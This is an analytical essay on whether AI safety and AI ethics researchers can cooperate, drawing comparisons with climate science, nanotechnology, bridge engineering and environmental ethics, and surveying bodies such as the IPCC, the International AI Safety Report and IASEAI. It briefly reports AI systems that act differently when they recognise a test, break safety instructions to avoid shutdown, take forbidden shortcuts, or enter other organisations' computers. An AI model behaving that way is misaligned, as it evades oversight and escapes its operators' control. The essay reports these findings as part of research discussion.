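Distrust between AI safety and AI ethics can stop a joint project before anyone discusses its budget. People who think the distrust is unnecessary sometimes point to climate research. In the August 2022 Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that climate researchers who study the present effects of warming don't tend to condemn those who study its long-term effects, and that people who project the worst cases don't tend to accuse anyone working on heat waves of wasting time. She thought the AI field would be much healthier if it were similar.

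The blogger Scott Alexander had used climate change a year earlier to make a narrower point, in reply to the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu had written in the Washington Post that people should fear what AI was already doing to jobs and civil liberties, and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (Alexander, 2021) parodies this with someone who argues that climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, so nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100.

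Alexander's comparison makes the logical point that a present harm is not evidence against a greater harm later, whether the subject is AI, the climate or the stock market. Piper's comparison is about how researchers treat each other, so it works only if AI research shares whatever keeps climate researchers on good terms.

### One process or two

Eugene Norman, a reader of Alexander's blog, objected that future climate change is the same thing as present climate change, only accelerated, whereas narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, need not lead to superintelligence, and he was sure that it would not.

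In his reply, *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander agreed that a formula for deciding who gets parole will never become superintelligent. But he thought the division between narrow and general AI was misleading, because some programs learn, and the range of things they can learn keeps widening. AlphaZero, which DeepMind had built to teach itself Go, reached world-champion level at chess within a day and then did the same with shogi. Alexander expected later systems to learn whole professions, and eventually to pursue long-term goals.

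This answers Norman only for systems that learn a wide range of tasks. Showing that a parole formula treats Black prisoners unfairly is useful work, but it may reveal nothing about how a more capable agent would behave. Alexander accepted part of the objection in his original essay. He wrote that people have always misused technology, but a technology with its own aims would be new, so it is fair for some people to worry about it separately.

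### Five conditions

Norman's objection concerns only one way in which the two subjects might differ. A comparison with another science is a good guide to how AI researchers could get along if five conditions hold in both cases:

- One causal process produces the present harm and the future one, so research on either is informative about the other.
- Both groups accept the same kinds of evidence.
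- Success has a common measure, so people can compare two projects without first settling a moral dispute.
- Remedies for one problem help with the other, or at least do not make it worse.
- Neither group denies that the other's problem exists.

Five features of climate research plausibly explain why the researchers in Piper's example rarely fight, though nobody has shown that all five are necessary. The same greenhouse gases cause today's warming and the warming of 2100, since carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a century or more. Researchers who study present and future warming rely on the same physics and can check their models against past temperatures. They all measure emissions in tonnes and warming in degrees, and hardly any of them doubt that the planet is warming now or that it will go on warming.

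The remedies overlap much less. Cutting emissions limits warming later in the century but will do little about the heat waves of the next few summers. Opening cooling centres protects a city's residents without slowing the warming. This difference matters little to people who only study effects at different dates, but people who recommend remedies compete for the same budgets and have often quarrelled.

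### The taboo on adaptation

For years, many environmentalists were wary of adaptation, which means preparing for a changed climate with measures such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops. They feared it would weaken mitigation, the effort to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Pielke, Prins and colleagues argued in *Nature* that this taboo could no longer last (*Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, 2007). One of their reasons was that people would need protection long before any change in the world's energy supply could help them. According to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, they considered adaptation as important as mitigation.

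Al Gore, the former American vice-president, had been a prominent opponent of adaptation. Pielke (2008), in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, quotes him telling The Economist that year: "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention." Gore had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. The magazine illustrated the older view with the *Titanic*, where putting out a fire would have been desirable but changing course mattered more.

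*LA Times on Adaptation* (Pielke 2008) calls it insidious to assume that support for adaptation must reduce support for mitigation. Pielke called people like himself "nonskeptical heretics" because they accepted the science of climate change but disputed common beliefs about what to do. Some environmentalists treated them as climate sceptics anyway. Pielke was a party to the dispute, so his account of his opponents needs some caution, but Gore had no obvious reason to admit to a mistake he hadn't made.

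Piper's premise is therefore only partly right. She was writing about researchers who study the effects of climate change, and many of the people who resisted adaptation were campaigners and politicians. But AI safety and AI ethics researchers also recommend laws, tests and spending, so the dispute over adaptation is a closer parallel than the good relations between researchers who study heat waves and those who study sea levels.

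In that dispute, the people who cared most about the long term regarded helping those in danger sooner as a distraction, which is the reverse of the usual accusation about AI. The two sides quarrelled even though they agreed that the climate was changing. They lacked a remedy that served both purposes, and they lacked a common measure, because adaptation has no unit as simple as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

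### Geoengineering and moral hazard

A similar argument continues over solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry et al., 2022) explains that the technology is so undeveloped that scientists are debating only whether it deserves consideration and research funding, not yet whether to use it. The main objection to doing the research at all is a distraction argument known as moral hazard, the worry that people will make less effort to cut emissions once geoengineering seems a normal option.

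Several teams have tested whether hearing about geoengineering weakens support for climate change mitigation. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) gave some American participants information about geoengineering and asked all participants whether they would vote for a national carbon tax. Those given the information were significantly more likely to support the tax. The vote was hypothetical, though, and nobody had to pay the tax.

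In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Merk and Wagner studied what people did in an experiment with about 340,000 Facebook users. Some saw messages about solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air, and others saw ordinary climate messages. The geoengineering messages mostly did not change people's willingness to support a large American environmental charity. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and extreme framings.

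Other results are less reassuring. Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that a highly optimistic description of solar geoengineering could make Americans less supportive of cutting emissions. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues reported in 2017 that learning about carbon dioxide removal may have the same effect by making climate change seem less threatening. All four results are compatible if how people describe a remedy matters more than whether they mention it. Overselling a cheap remedy endangers mitigation more than explaining it in a balanced way does.

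These experiments have the same limitation as those on AI headlines, because they tested members of the public and not the officials who divide research budgets. An important difference from the AI case is that geoengineering might weaken support for mitigation by appearing to offer an easier solution to the same problem, whereas nobody thinks that research on hidden goals in AI systems would solve discrimination in hiring. A warning about a second danger seems less likely to make people complacent about the first than an apparent solution to the first would be.

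The fear of moral hazard can do damage by itself. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups of players try to prevent a simulated climate disaster, with one player in each group acting as the policymaker. The policymakers expected the others to make less effort if geoengineering was available, which discouraged them from using it. AI safety and AI ethics groups could likewise turn down a useful joint project if each expected to lose support to the other.

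### How the IPCC combines its subjects

Climate researchers have kept most of these subjects within one body despite the quarrels. Two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review published research for governments. It has three working groups, one on the physical science, one on impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and one on mitigation. Each group has its own authors and publishes its own report, and a synthesis report combines their findings. Government delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line.

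The groups can work separately because they use each other's results. Economists and energy specialists describe several ways emissions might develop. Physicists estimate how much warming each would cause, and ecologists, doctors and others estimate what that warming would do to forests, harvests and health. An expert on malaria can use the physicists' estimates without understanding how they model clouds. A degree of warming means the same thing to all the groups, and they share guidance on expressing uncertainty, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

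Other circumstances helped. Scientists had understood the basic physics of the greenhouse effect since the nineteenth century, long before they had to advise on policy. Governments wanted a common assessment because they were negotiating a climate treaty, which they signed in 1992. The IPCC does not distribute research money, so it can describe adaptation and mitigation side by side without deciding how much either should get.

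Even so, the IPCC did not prevent the taboo on adaptation, which lasted through much of the panel's first two decades. But Pielke and colleagues counted the IPCC's work and the British government's Stern Review on the economics of climate change among the signs that adaptation was back on the agenda. An assessment can keep bringing a neglected subject to governments' attention, but they may still choose not to fund it.

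### Whether AI has an equivalent

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers to it. It reviews research without recommending particular policies. These features make it look like an obvious candidate, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm.

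Roytburg and Miller's complaint that such reports largely neglect bias and fairness is therefore more justified for the 2026 edition than for the 2025 one. The newer edition still has sections on fraud, manipulation, jobs and human autonomy, all of which interest ethics researchers, but it does not assess bias as a subject in its own right. A minister who read nothing else would learn a lot about loss of control but little about discrimination.

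The omission was deliberate. The chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the work of a new United Nations panel. Governments may have influenced this decision. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the advisers they nominate help shape the scope, although the writers describe the advice as technical feedback only.

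Hostility to AI ethics is an unlikely explanation, since several people who have tried to connect the fields took part. Carina Prunkl, who proposed the four scales with Whittlestone, was one of the two lead writers. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charlotte Stix were in the writing group. Alondra Nelson, who with Lazar had asked on whose terms AI safety would proceed, was a senior adviser.

The 2026 edition is thus more like one of the IPCC's working groups than the whole IPCC. The UN panel it defers to has a much wider remit. The General Assembly established the panel in 2025, and the panel's first findings, published on 1 July 2026, cover seven domains, including security, the economy and human rights. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) says that badly designed or poorly tested systems can contribute to discrimination, and also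 that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous ones. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | United Nations panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Climate change | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
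| Structure | Three working groups and a synthesis | One writing team | Forty members, seven domains |
| Who settles the wording | Authors write the reports, governments approve the summaries | The chair and the writing team | The members, by broad consensus |

The UN panel comes closer to the IPCC in scope, but its procedure is looser. It works by broad consensus, so no member has to endorse every point. This makes it easier for people from different fields to publish together, but readers can't tell who disagreed about what. Governments don't have to approve the panel's wording, so it can work faster and publish findings that a government dislikes. But governments that never agreed to the text will find it easier to ignore.

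The General Assembly's resolution excludes military uses from the panel's work, which leaves a large gap. The panel cannot assess an autonomous weapon that mistakes civilians for fighters, though such a weapon concerns both fields.

*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, recommended an arrangement more like the IPCC's. Working groups would each report on their own subject, with an update six months later, and a committee would use their findings to draft an annual report. Specialists in discrimination and in loss of control could then keep their own standards of evidence. The committee would still have to look for problems no group had covered. The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio founded, expects the next annual report to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

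### The five conditions for AI in 2026

The case that one process produces both kinds of harm is stronger than when Norman objected to it in 2021. The hiring audit and the shortcut test both used commercial language models, so a change in how a company trains its models could affect both discrimination and obedience. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is correct, there is also a social link between present harms and a catastrophe. But Norman's objection still applies to the simple, task-specific systems that many public agencies and employers use. And while physicists can estimate the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide, no one can calculate how today's misbehaviour will change as AI systems improve.

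Standards of evidence have moved a little closer, because safety researchers now have more to observe. In 2021, Alexander mentioned an AI that behaved well when it recognised a test and badly afterwards, as a laboratory curiosity. Five years later, the United Nations panel lists models' ability to recognise tests among the general obstacles to evaluating them, and describes laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Ethics researchers who distrust speculation can examine these experiments. However, the results are harder to trust when a model behaves differently during a test, a problem that climate scientists do not have with the atmosphere.

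Evidence about present harms can also be uncertain. Alexander pointed out that Acemoglu's own research had found that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs, but had found no discernible effect on employment across whole occupations or industries. The UN panel's members cite a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and effects close to zero in Denmark. They do not think this research yet allows a clear conclusion. Harms that are already happening can be hard to measure, so an argument about priorities should not assume that present harms are well established.

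Some remedies help both fields. Alexander's example was interpretability research, which might explain how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions and reveal whether a more advanced system is hiding its goals. Testing models in more languages is another, since it would make them fairer and harder to misuse. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, and that safeguards may miss local kinds of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money. Open model weights remain a point of conflict, although they let a country adapt a model to its own languages and keep sensitive data at home.

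Fewer people now seem to deny that the other field's problem exists. Acemoglu, who told readers in 2021 to stop worrying about superintelligence, is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has a section on loss of control. His role doesn't prove that he changed his mind, since the report has a disclaimer that it need not represent any adviser's views. The UN panel is somewhat better evidence. Its forty members come from many disciplines and every region, and they broadly agreed that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But they are a selected group, and they could agree on "may" while disagreeing widely about how likely those outcomes are.

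Long-term AI risk research and applied AI ethics have made no visible progress towards a common measure of success. Nobody has a unit that could count both the applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejects and a change in the chance of losing control of AI. Climate researchers also lack a common unit for adaptation and mitigation, but the IPCC manages without one because it describes the options and leaves spending decisions to others. A joint scientific panel on AI could do the same, but a joint research fund would have to decide the spending itself.

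## Comparisons with nanotechnology, engineering and environmental ethics

Governments often have to divide money between groups of researchers who share no measure of success. The American government faced such a choice in the early 2000s over nanotechnology, the control of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres. (A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick.)

### Molecular machines and the money for nanotechnology

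K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything by putting reactive molecules exactly where a computer directed. He thought they could end pollution and greatly extend life, but warned that assemblers able to copy themselves would threaten life on Earth. He wanted society to prepare before anyone built one. Meanwhile, chemists were making simpler products, such as sunscreens containing tiny particles, and toxicologists were studying what such particles did to the body. This report compares Drexler's position to that of AI safety researchers at the time, and the toxicologists' work to an audit of a system in use.

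Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. He argued that a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. He also feared that talk of danger would cost the whole field public support, as Rudy Baum (2003) explains in *Nanotechnology*, his introduction to four letters between Smalley and Eric Drexler.

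Drexler replied that assemblers needed no such fingers, just as enzymes, the molecules that drive reactions in living cells, need none. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler then explained that his factories would use conveyors and devices for positioning molecules instead of enzymes. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that a machine could control very few reactions this way. How many it could control was a real scientific question, but neither man had an experiment that could answer it.

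The letters appeared on 1 December 2003, two days before a law authorising large federal spending on nanotechnology came into force. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of Drexler's molecular manufacturing. The final text, now in the U.S. Code, called only for the National Research Council to study whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. This was already known, because molecules arrange themselves when water freezes. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, reported that an official of an industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study.

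The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) considered Drexler's ideas anyway, because its committee chose to address the broader question too. The report found that the arguments for molecular manufacturing used accepted science, but that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would be. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 writing on space rockets, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory. This seems a fair test for a speculative field, because nobody has to decide in advance whether the speculation is right.

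The money went to mainstream nanotechnology. Federal funding since 2001 exceeds $45 billion, including the 2025 request, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden’s 2025 Budget*. In 2023, the President's science advisers, PCAST (2023), considered the field mature enough to recommend ending or substantially revising the 2003 law. The request for 2026 was $1.45 billion. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) divides the programme into five areas: basic research, applications, equipment, training, and responsible development, where toxicology would naturally fit.

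The people who built things won out over both Drexler and the toxicologists, an outcome that both AI safety and AI ethics have reason to fear. Drexler's vision may even have helped attract funding for his opponents' research. The New Atlantis quotes a congressman who looked forward to "an age of self-replication" and argues that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision when they voted for what was mostly materials science.

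### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

Philosophers also disagreed about how much attention to give to machines that nobody had built. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised arguments that begin with a possible technology and end by treating it as though it had arrived. For example, it is harmless to say that if doctors could ever stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But dropping the "if" turns this remote possibility into a present duty, so that anyone who doubts research on ageing is already complicit in murder.

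Nordmann thought such arguments relied on credulity, and that people could not intelligibly judge beings so different from themselves. He also called ethical concern a scarce resource that ethicists should not waste on incredible futures, a distraction argument he made sixteen years before the *Nature* editorial on AI. The neglected subjects he listed included brain implants that already changed patients' moods and networks of electronic tags that tracked people and goods. He accepted some discussion of the future. With global warming, he wrote, people had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, rather than working out an ethics for life under water.

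Some of Nordmann's examples look different now. He criticised a workshop note on devices that let paralysed people spell out words. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and the note suggested that they might match natural speech by 2020. In 2023, two research teams reported implants that reached 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic but not absurd. Nordmann's separate point that such devices do not read thoughts still holds, because the implants decode attempts to speak.

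Another of Nordmann's examples was about AI. Bostrom had written in 2006 that it was a big assumption that there would be no human-level AI by 2050, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann took this as an inference from "not certainly impossible" to "as likely as not", but Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility.

*Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) cites Rebecca Roache, who had replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientists would have to make their choices without ethical guidance, and some of the most important work in ethics would be impossible. A sufficiently terrible outcome can deserve preparation even when it is unlikely. Roache therefore cared less about whether a subject is speculative than about whether working on it is the most valuable thing an ethicist can do.

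Nordmann and Rip answered that preparation takes time away from other questions. By 2009 there were more than a hundred papers and reports on the ethics of nanotechnology, and Nordmann and Rip thought most of this work was too futuristic. Ethicists had paid a lot of attention to devices that might read thoughts but little to the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals. They also noticed that the keenest promoters of nanotechnology were the first to ask for ethical debate, since debating a promised device makes the promise look credible.

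The two sides are closer than they seem, because anyone who thinks ethicists should do whatever is most valuable must also compare opportunity costs, as Nordmann and Rip recommend. They still disagree about how likely and how neglected each problem is. Nordmann's claim that ethical concern is scarce also needs evidence that the supply is fixed. The boom in nanoethics produced a dedicated journal and at least ten books, so the exciting scenarios may have attracted people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

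Several writers drew conclusions about how to organise nanoethics. Grunwald accepted speculation about future technology but thought it belonged to "explorative philosophy" and could never count as applied ethics, which would separate the two institutionally. Swierstra and Rip (2007), in *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics*, suggested that there might be no specific nano-ethics, only an ethics of new technologies with recurring arguments. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in The New Atlantis, cast doubt on whether the field could follow bioethics, which had begun with existing medical practices. AI ethics easily meets that standard, though most AI safety research in 2007 would not have.

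### Why AI is different from assemblers

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book, whereas AI systems have become far more capable. Researchers can now run experiments such as the shortcut test, and companies have had to explain how their agents got into other organisations' computers. A funder who applied the National Research Council's standard would have rejected much of AI safety in 2007 but could accept a good deal of it in 2026. Part of the field still relies, as Drexler did, on arguments that experiments haven't tested, because no experiment has yet shown what a system far more capable than people would do.

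In 2007, a funder could not easily have known which of the two technologies would advance. This uncertainty is a reason to give speculative fields a little money early and more when experiments begin to work, and not to treat the failure of one prediction as evidence against another.

AI also differs from nanotechnology in that research on current harms and research on long-term risks can study the same system. An AI company can test one model both for discrimination and for forbidden shortcuts, whereas a toxicologist who tests the particles in sunscreen learns nothing about molecular assemblers. AI would therefore lose more than nanotechnology did from putting the two kinds of research in separate organisations.

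### Three cases of scientists influencing policy

Stix and Maas use the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley as a warning. They think the media split an uncertain subject into two irreconcilable camps, and that researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in developing nanotechnology responsibly. How much damage this did is unclear. Congress funded the research and ordered a study of responsible development, in the same law that left out molecular manufacturing.

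Stix and Maas's second case is recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1975, scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety standards, and Stix and Maas credit the meeting's openness with encouraging an informed public debate. But the organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The scientists reached agreement partly by concentrating on laboratory accidents and postponing the harder ethical questions, and an alliance between AI safety and AI ethics could easily do the same.

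The third case concerns defences against nuclear missiles. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists came to oppose such defences, because each side might respond to the other's by building more missiles. They agreed on concrete policy goals and kept in touch with both American officials and Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas think that the group prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, though both governments also wanted to avoid the expense of an arms race. The wider scientific community was divided, as Edward Teller and other prominent scientists supported missile defence.

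Although three selected cases can't show that unity caused the successes, they suggest how much unity might be enough. For example, the physicists and social scientists who opposed missile defence agreed on a policy without merging their disciplines, much as in an incompletely theorised agreement.

### Bridges and computer security

Engineers treat keeping a bridge from falling down as part of designing it, not as a job for a separate profession of ethicists. Some people conclude that AI needs no separate field of ethics either, since a harmful AI system is a badly designed one. They also worry that people who call their subject ethics will regard opponents as wicked when they are only mistaken.

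*Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, which reports Yudkowsky's own bridge comparison, gives an example of the kind of problem he thinks researchers should work on. The task is to make a very intelligent system produce two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive. In his view, builders who need a complete theory of ethics to do this safely have made a serious design mistake and should start again.

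Bridge builders rely on outsiders more than the comparison suggests. After several large steel bridges collapsed during construction around 1970, Britain tightened its rules on independent checking, and a separate organisation now checks the design of the most complex road bridges. Planners, politicians and courts also have much of the say in where a bridge should go and whose homes should make way for it.

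Computer security illustrates the risk of separating safety work from development. For a long time, many programmers wrote software without much thought for attackers, while a separate profession found the vulnerabilities and patched the worst of them. Some people concerned with AI safety fear a similar result if safety becomes a separate discipline from machine learning, with developers building whatever they like and safety specialists arriving too late to change the design.

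Software companies have since brought some of this work in-house. In 2002, Microsoft paused development of Windows for several weeks to teach its programmers to find security flaws in their own code. Independent researchers remained useful because they find flaws that a company has missed or would prefer to keep quiet, and many companies now pay them for their reports. Security has therefore become a little more like bridge building, where the builders are responsible for safety and someone else checks their work.

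AI safety and AI ethics both need people inside development teams and people outside them. Suppose a company is developing an agent to screen job applicants. A specialist on the development team can change the training data or limit the agent's access to medical records before other parts of the design depend on that data or access. But she works for a manager who wants to release the product. An outside auditor can fail the agent without risking a promotion, but sees only what the company provides and may arrive when changes are expensive.

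Loi and colleagues' count of job advertisements suggests that companies hire more people to work on catastrophic risks. If so, AI safety may have more trouble staying independent, and AI ethics may have more trouble influencing designs early.

Bridge designers and their checkers can work in this way because they agree on what a good bridge is. European design rules, for example, aim for a chance of about 1 in 14,000 that an ordinary structure will fail within fifty years, and both firms can calculate whether a design meets that target. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for a hiring agent without choosing between ideas of fairness, because a tool that recommends equal shares of two groups may make more mistakes about one of them. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a model has a hidden goal, either.

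The strawberry problem avoids much of the disagreement about what result is wanted, because its task has a narrow, easily described result. But companies sell agents for tasks such as hiring, where people disagree about the result they want. When the specification is clear, as when a shutdown control must work every time, engineers should do the work, with an independent check. While the specification is still disputed, engineers have no special authority to settle it, and the people the system affects need a way to take part.

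### Animals and ecosystems

Disagreement about what counts as a good outcome can also divide people who seem like natural allies. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws an encouraging lesson from the development of environmental ethics, that speculation can bring out values people would otherwise ignore. Less encouragingly, defenders of animals and defenders of nature discovered during that development that they valued different things. The comparison of their quarrel with AI is this report's, not the paper's.

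In 1949, the ecologist Aldo Leopold proposed a "land ethic", under which an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of a living community. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that the suffering of animals matters as much as similar suffering in people. Both rejected the view that only people matter, so they could easily seem to be on the same side.

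J. Baird Callicott argued in "Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair" (1980) that animal liberation and environmental ethics were separate positions. He distinguished an ethics centered on people, one centered on individual animals that can suffer and one centered on whole ecosystems, and held that the last two were as far from each other as from the first. If deer are destroying a forest, the land ethic, which puts the ecosystem first, may require hunting them. Peter Singer's ethics, which centers on individual animals, gives the forest no value apart from the creatures in it that can feel.

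Mark Sagoff reached a harsher conclusion in "Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Bad Marriage, Quick Divorce" (1984). Most wild animals die young, from hunger, cold, disease or predators. Sagoff argued that anyone who gave priority to reducing animal suffering would have to rescue them, even if that meant managing the wilderness like a farm, which an environmentalist could not accept.

Callicott later regretted how far he had pushed animal liberation and environmental ethics apart. In "Back Together Again" (1988), he borrowed the philosopher Mary Midgley's idea that people and domestic animals have always lived in mixed communities. He argued that people belong to several communities at once, including families, mixed communities and ecosystems, and have duties in each. This theory covers both concerns but doesn't settle which duty comes first when they conflict. Callicott later proposed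 rules for ranking them.

An attempt to remove an invasive species shows why the ranking matters. American grey squirrels displace the native red squirrel in Europe. In 1997, Italian wildlife officials began trapping and killing grey squirrels in Piedmont as a trial eradication. Animal rights groups took the officials to court, and the eradication stopped. The officials won the case in 2000, but by then the squirrels had spread too far to eradicate.

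Both sides cared about squirrels, but the officials wanted to save a species, while their opponents saw no reason why a grey squirrel's life should be worth less than a red one's. Better population counts would not have settled this disagreement, although they could have clarified how many more squirrels a later cull would kill. If 1,000 squirrels increase by 40% a year, there are about 2,700 after three years. Someone who counts individual deaths might therefore prefer an early cull to a late one, but would still prefer no cull. Research on squirrel contraceptives might serve both sides better, provided it worked quickly enough.

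AI safety and AI ethics researchers can similarly disagree over whether to put the whole or the individual first. Suppose a government proposes to scan everyone's conversations with AI systems for signs of a planned biological attack. A safety researcher might support this because an attack could threaten humanity. An ethics researcher might object that the scan would violate the privacy of millions of innocent people, and that false alarms would fall mostly on groups the police already watch. Both want to protect people, and sharing the name "AI safety" would not help them decide whether the scan is justified.

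The history suggests that the two groups should keep their theories separate but work together on particular cases. They could study the scan's accuracy together, then separately advise a public authority that must decide by a deadline. In Piedmont, the lack of a quick way to decide harmed red squirrels as much as the disagreement did.

The comparison exaggerates the conflict in AI, however. A cull has to kill some animals to save others, whereas testing an AI system for hidden goals doesn't require anyone to tolerate discrimination. Extinction would also kill every individual whose rights an ethics researcher wants to protect, so the two fields' values overlap much more than Singer's and Leopold's. Much of the dispute in AI is about how likely a catastrophe is, and evidence could change those estimates.

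The table applies the five conditions from the comparison with climate research, and its entries are rough judgements. The squirrel case meets the first two conditions but still ended in court, which suggests that shared facts are not enough when people must make a joint decision and have no common measure.

| Condition | Assemblers and existing nanomaterials | Bridge designers and independent checkers | Animal and environmental ethics |
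|---|---|---|---|
| One causal process | No | Yes | Yes, in the case of the squirrels |
| Same kinds of evidence | No, theory against laboratory tests | Yes | Mostly |
| Common measure of success | No | Yes, the probability of failure | No, individual welfare against whole species |
| Compatible remedies | Mostly, with little overlap | Yes | Sometimes, but not in a cull |
| Neither denies the other's problem | No, Smalley thought assemblers impossible | Yes | Mostly on the facts, less so on their moral importance |

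## Institutions that have joined or separated the two fields

Since about 2012, universities, companies and governments have brought AI safety and AI ethics together in one building, association, institute or law, and have sometimes separated them again. None of these arrangements was a controlled experiment, so each case can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often to expect it.

### Conferences and forums

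The ninth AIES conference took place in Malmö from 12 to 14 October 2026. According to AAAI (2026), the learned society that publishes its proceedings, the programme chairs come each year from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy. The organisers therefore already have a mix of disciplines that many people recommend for joint work.

AIES still focuses mostly on AI ethics. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists four keynotes, on threats to human rights, AI in the Nordic public sector, the limits of "responsible AI", and what AI researchers can learn from computer security. Judging by the titles, only the last comes close to AI safety. In the collection that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied, only 21 AIES and FAccT papers engaged closely with both fields and combined them. A philosopher, a lawyer and a computer scientist can all work in AI ethics,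 so a committee with all three can still lack anyone who studies loss of control.

Safety researchers meet online and at workshops attached to the large machine-learning conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why many prefer the online forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers can get detailed comments much sooner on LessWrong.

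The AI Alignment Forum is more selective than LessWrong. It admits members who have earned "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Its moderators say that having a job in AI alignment isn't enough. An expert on discrimination could comment on LessWrong like anyone else, but would have to impress the safety community by its own standards before joining the forum. The rule probably also keeps out a lot of poor work.

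Some technical researchers, like ethics researchers, are outside the AI safety community. According to Transformer, researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability don't engage properly with the mainstream conferences and so tend to "rediscover" existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has collected safety researchers' reasons for not publishing at such conferences, one of which was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. A new joint conference would not change the habits of people who see no use for existing ones.

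### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The most deliberate attempt to join the fields is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit founded in 2024. Its president is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned for years about loss of control. It held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before an intergovernmental summit on AI. Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote by video, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes. Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford, both well-known critics of the AI industry, also took part. Russell had signed the pause letter in 2023 and Mitchell had co-written the reply to it, so the conference at least brought together people from both sides of that dispute.

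The association held its second conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in February 2026. The proceedings, which run to at least 650 pages and include a paper by Roytburg and Miller, appear on the same website as those of AIES. Safety researchers who once had only preprints and forums can now publish beside ethics researchers.

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and the CDAC Network have also joined the association as affiliates, and the network's executive director now sits on the council that develops the association's policies. The network says the association's strategy is to develop the technical foundations of "provably safe and ethical AI" and to press for enforceable rules that go beyond what companies impose on themselves. Enforceable rules would suit both fields, but the technical aim fits AI safety better, because there is no single definition of fairness that a system could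 be proved to meet.

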